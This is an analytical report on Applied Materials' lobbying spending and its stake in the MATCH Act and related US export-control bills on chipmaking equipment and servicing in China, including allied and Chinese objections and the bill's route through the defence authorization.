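The 2026 figure comes from Quiver Quantitative (2026), which tracks corporate disclosures, and is a little below the pace of mid-2025. Applied reported $860,000 for the second quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative (2025), and the same amount for the third, according to Legis1, another tracking service.

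Applied Materials' lobbying spending is small for a company of its size. The 2025 total was about 0.04% of its China revenue that year. Applied also pays for lobbying through its trade associations. It reports paying about $1 million in 2025 dues to US trade, business and civic associations, which attributed roughly a fifth of that to lobbying.

Export controls probably explain some of the increase in Applied's lobbying spending, but nobody outside the company can say how much, because companies report one total per quarter and do not divide it by subject. Spending rose 58% in 2022, the year of the October rule, but Congress also passed large subsidies for American chip factories that year. In 2025 Applied lobbied on H.R. 1, the year's main tax law.

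### The bills Applied lobbied on

In its lobbying filing for the second quarter of 2025, Applied listed export control policy, China trade policy and limits on outbound investment, but named no bills on these topics. It named the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act in its third-quarter filing and the MATCH Act in its filing for the first quarter of 2026. Sponsors introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April, two days after that quarter ended, so Applied was presumably lobbying on a draft.

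A lobbying disclosure does not show which side the client is on, because the standard form has no space for support or opposition. Tanielian's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a lobbying firm's filing on chip equipment, uses this form, which has spaces for the issues, the agencies contacted and the lobbyists' names.

Applied has also lobbied on the CHIP EQUIP Act, which would stop chipmakers that take federal subsidies from buying Chinese machines. Applied would clearly gain from that, so its position is easy to guess. Its position on the MATCH Act is harder to guess, because the original version would have reduced Applied's sales, while later versions mostly restrict its competitors.

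### Looser rules or equal rules

Applied complains in its annual report and in Dickerson's remarks to investors that the rules restrict it more than its foreign competitors. The company did not reject export controls as such in either case. American toolmakers in general argue that they still do not compete on equal terms, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026).

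The US government could put Applied and its foreign competitors on equal terms by loosening its own rules or by getting its allies to tighten theirs. Applied's remarks are compatible with both. Applied would presumably prefer looser US rules, which would give it back customers it has lost, whereas tighter allied rules would only stop Tokyo Electron and others from serving those customers. But a company that has just settled a case over shipments to SMIC is in a weak position to ask for looser rules, and Congress can more easily accept a complaint about fairness.

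### The MATCH Act as introduced

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the House. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led the Senate version. The original House text restricted certain machines throughout China and nearly everything at certain Chinese factories.

The countrywide restrictions applied to machines and components that China could not yet make in high volume at a quality close to the market leader's. The text listed some of these outright:

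- deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machines, the most advanced kind that ASML can still sell in China;
- cryogenic etching machines, which work at very low temperatures;
- machines that deposit cobalt;
- machines that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between stacked chips.

It also presumed that anything under code 3B001 was covered. Applied sells deposition and etching machines, so it could have lost sales under these provisions, including sales to factories making older chips.

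The bill's factory restrictions would have covered any Chinese plant making advanced chips. They would also have covered every plant that had ever belonged to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker, whatever the plant made. Suppliers would have needed a licence for even the simplest item, and the agencies would have refused it. This would have affected Applied most at Hua Hong and CXMT, because, as CNAS points out, the bill would have restricted these two companies for the first time. The letters BIS reportedly sent in April covered only two of Hua Hong's factories.

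Existing foreign-owned plants were exempt as long as they stayed foreign-owned. Applied could therefore have kept supplying Samsung in Xi'an or TSMC in Nanjing.

The bill defined servicing very broadly. It included installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote help, and even passing on good maintenance practice.

Allied governments would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. The agencies could extend this once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that an ally was taking verifiable steps. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to the ally's exports. It would claim authority over foreign machines that contained any controlled American content or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. All modern chipmaking machines contain chips, so the controls would have covered nearly all of them. Washington could lift these controls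 once the ally had adopted its own.

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the bill's controls as almost immutable because no later president could relax them alone. This is an overstatement for the bill's original text, which would have expired after five years.

### What changed in committee

Within two weeks Baumgartner had prepared a much narrower substitute. According to Reuters, it dropped many restrictions, including the countrywide limit on cryogenic etching machines, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. It kept the countrywide limit on ASML's immersion machines. It would bar foreign firms from selling to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC for use in factories where Washington already prohibited American tools. Companies would still need a licence to service machines in covered factories, but the agencies would no longer have to refuse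 it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then approved the bill.

This was a big improvement for Applied. The remaining countrywide limit covers a type of machine it does not make, and the factory restrictions now fall mainly on foreign companies. Hua Hong, which makes 28-nanometre chips, is not among the three chipmakers in Reuters' account of the new version. Applied expects 28-nanometre production to lead its growth in China.

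At least one cut mattered less than it appeared to. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* notes that existing controls already kept cryogenic etching machines from Chinese chipmakers.

Reuters attributes these changes to pushback from allies and US technology companies, and says the first version of the bill upset the industry at home and abroad, but it does not name Applied. Applied had lobbied on the bill and the changes suited it, so it probably wanted at least some of them. However, there is no direct evidence of what its lobbyists requested.

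### The servicing gap

American toolmakers may not service machines in advanced Chinese factories without a licence. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines there, including ones they can no longer sell there. Both keep full-time staff at Chinese plants to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter of the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that the Dutch and Japanese governments have quietly restricted some supply and servicing of advanced factories. The gap may therefore be narrower than ChinaTalk suggests, though the bill's sponsors clearly think it is still worth closing.

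ChinaTalk says that allied toolmakers get as much as 25% of their income from servicing equipment in China. This looks too high for ASML, because CSIS puts all of ASML's China business, including new machines, at 27% of its 2025 revenue.

Closing the gap would help Applied less than the talk of fairness implies. If Tokyo Electron had to leave an advanced SMIC factory, Applied still could not take its place. Applied would benefit indirectly, because Tokyo Electron would have less money for research and Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to design their production lines around Japanese machines. That could help Applied win orders at the factories it is still allowed to supply.

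Chinese toolmakers might gain more. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese machines for etching and deposition, Applied's main product lines, are at or near the level needed for advanced production, although their makers would struggle to replace Tokyo Electron's machines quickly. China is much further behind in lithography, so the bill would probably damage Chinese chipmaking most in that market, where Applied does not compete.

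Nobody knows how quickly Chinese factories would run into trouble without foreign servicing. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the field engineers are Chinese and could keep doing the same work for another employer. Parts are a more serious problem. For example, the lasers in ASML's machines wear out, and they usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to replace them.

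### The case for tighter controls

Ricketts and Kim share the toolmakers' complaint. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), Ricketts says the present arrangement "puts American companies last", because allied companies step in when American ones have to stop selling. His other main argument is that China can easily get round restrictions on named companies by buying through subsidiaries and front companies. A countrywide ban removes the need to identify the real buyer.

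This second argument is the stronger one. Applied could lawfully continue supplying unlisted affiliates of SMIC, and the affiliates rule is still suspended. A countrywide ban on a type of machine applies regardless of ownership records or what a supplier knew about a factory. But it also covers factories that make only ordinary chips, which are the customers Applied most wants to keep.

CNAS also argues that time matters, because allied companies can still sell China older lithography machines capable of making AI chips, and servicing keeps installed machines running longer. In April, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

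CNAS answers the objection that toolmakers would lose revenue by arguing that demand for AI chips is growing fast enough to make the loss manageable. Applied's recent growth outside China supports this, though that growth might not last in a downturn. CNAS also concedes that it is hard to ask allied companies to give up revenue from China while American firms may still sell some AI chips there.

Benson and Linafelter make the fullest case against the bill. They warn that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would worsen a severe shortage of memory chips, whose prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, but they do not estimate how much supply would disappear. They also expect China to retaliate, as it did in 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of the chipmaker Nexperia that year, partly because of US pressure over the affiliates rule, and China's response disrupted supply chains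 as far away as Honda's plants in Mexico.

They are less convincing when they say the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls beyond those agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls. Both countries tightened their national rules on chipmaking machines in 2023 without waiting for the group to agree.

Benson and Linafelter also argue that new limits would push China to build its own machines sooner and would deprive the West of its leverage. But they report that in December 2025 Beijing began requiring Chinese factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. If Beijing enforces that rule, Applied will lose Chinese orders whether or not Congress passes the MATCH Act. The leverage argument is strongest for lithography, where Chinese suppliers meet only about 1% of the country's needs.

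### Dutch and Chinese objections

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic harm (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*). It considers the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Late that month, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said it would damage American interests too.

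ASML declined to comment to Reuters on the April version, but it has a clear financial interest, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML sold €10.2 billion of equipment and services in China in 2024, so if the estimate is for a single year, it implies the loss of most of that market. The softer servicing terms make a loss that large less likely.

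China also objects to the bill. When senators moved to attach it to defence legislation in July, the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The embassy did not say how China would respond, but Applied would be an obvious target for retaliation because it makes more than a quarter of its sales in China.

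### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The MATCH Act's supporters want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, senators added the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to a package of amendments to their version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

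On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico. Drawing on Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Faisal adds that the MATCH Act keeps the 150-day deadline for allies, and that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

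As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, so the lists of machines and factories could still change. Both chambers must then pass the defence bill and the president must sign it. The equipment measure could also be removed late in the process, as happened in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to strip an earlier AI chip measure from that year's defence bill.

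### AI chip controls

Applied's position on AI chip controls is not clear from its lobbying filings. In 2025 the company listed the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act, which concerns finished chips, in those filings, but it did not have to say whether it supported the bill.

The two AI chip bills attached to the defence legislation would affect Applied only indirectly. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped overseas. Neither bill appears in Quiver Quantitative's extract from Applied's filing for early 2026. If Applied lobbied on November's remote access rule in the last quarter of 2026, the disclosure is not due until January 2027.

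Applied has less at stake in limits on China's access to foreign AI processors than in the MATCH Act. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so a ban on Blackwell sales would hardly change how many machines Nvidia's suppliers order. Chinese AI companies that cannot buy or rent foreign processors would need more Chinese ones, but Applied is least able to supply the factories that make them.
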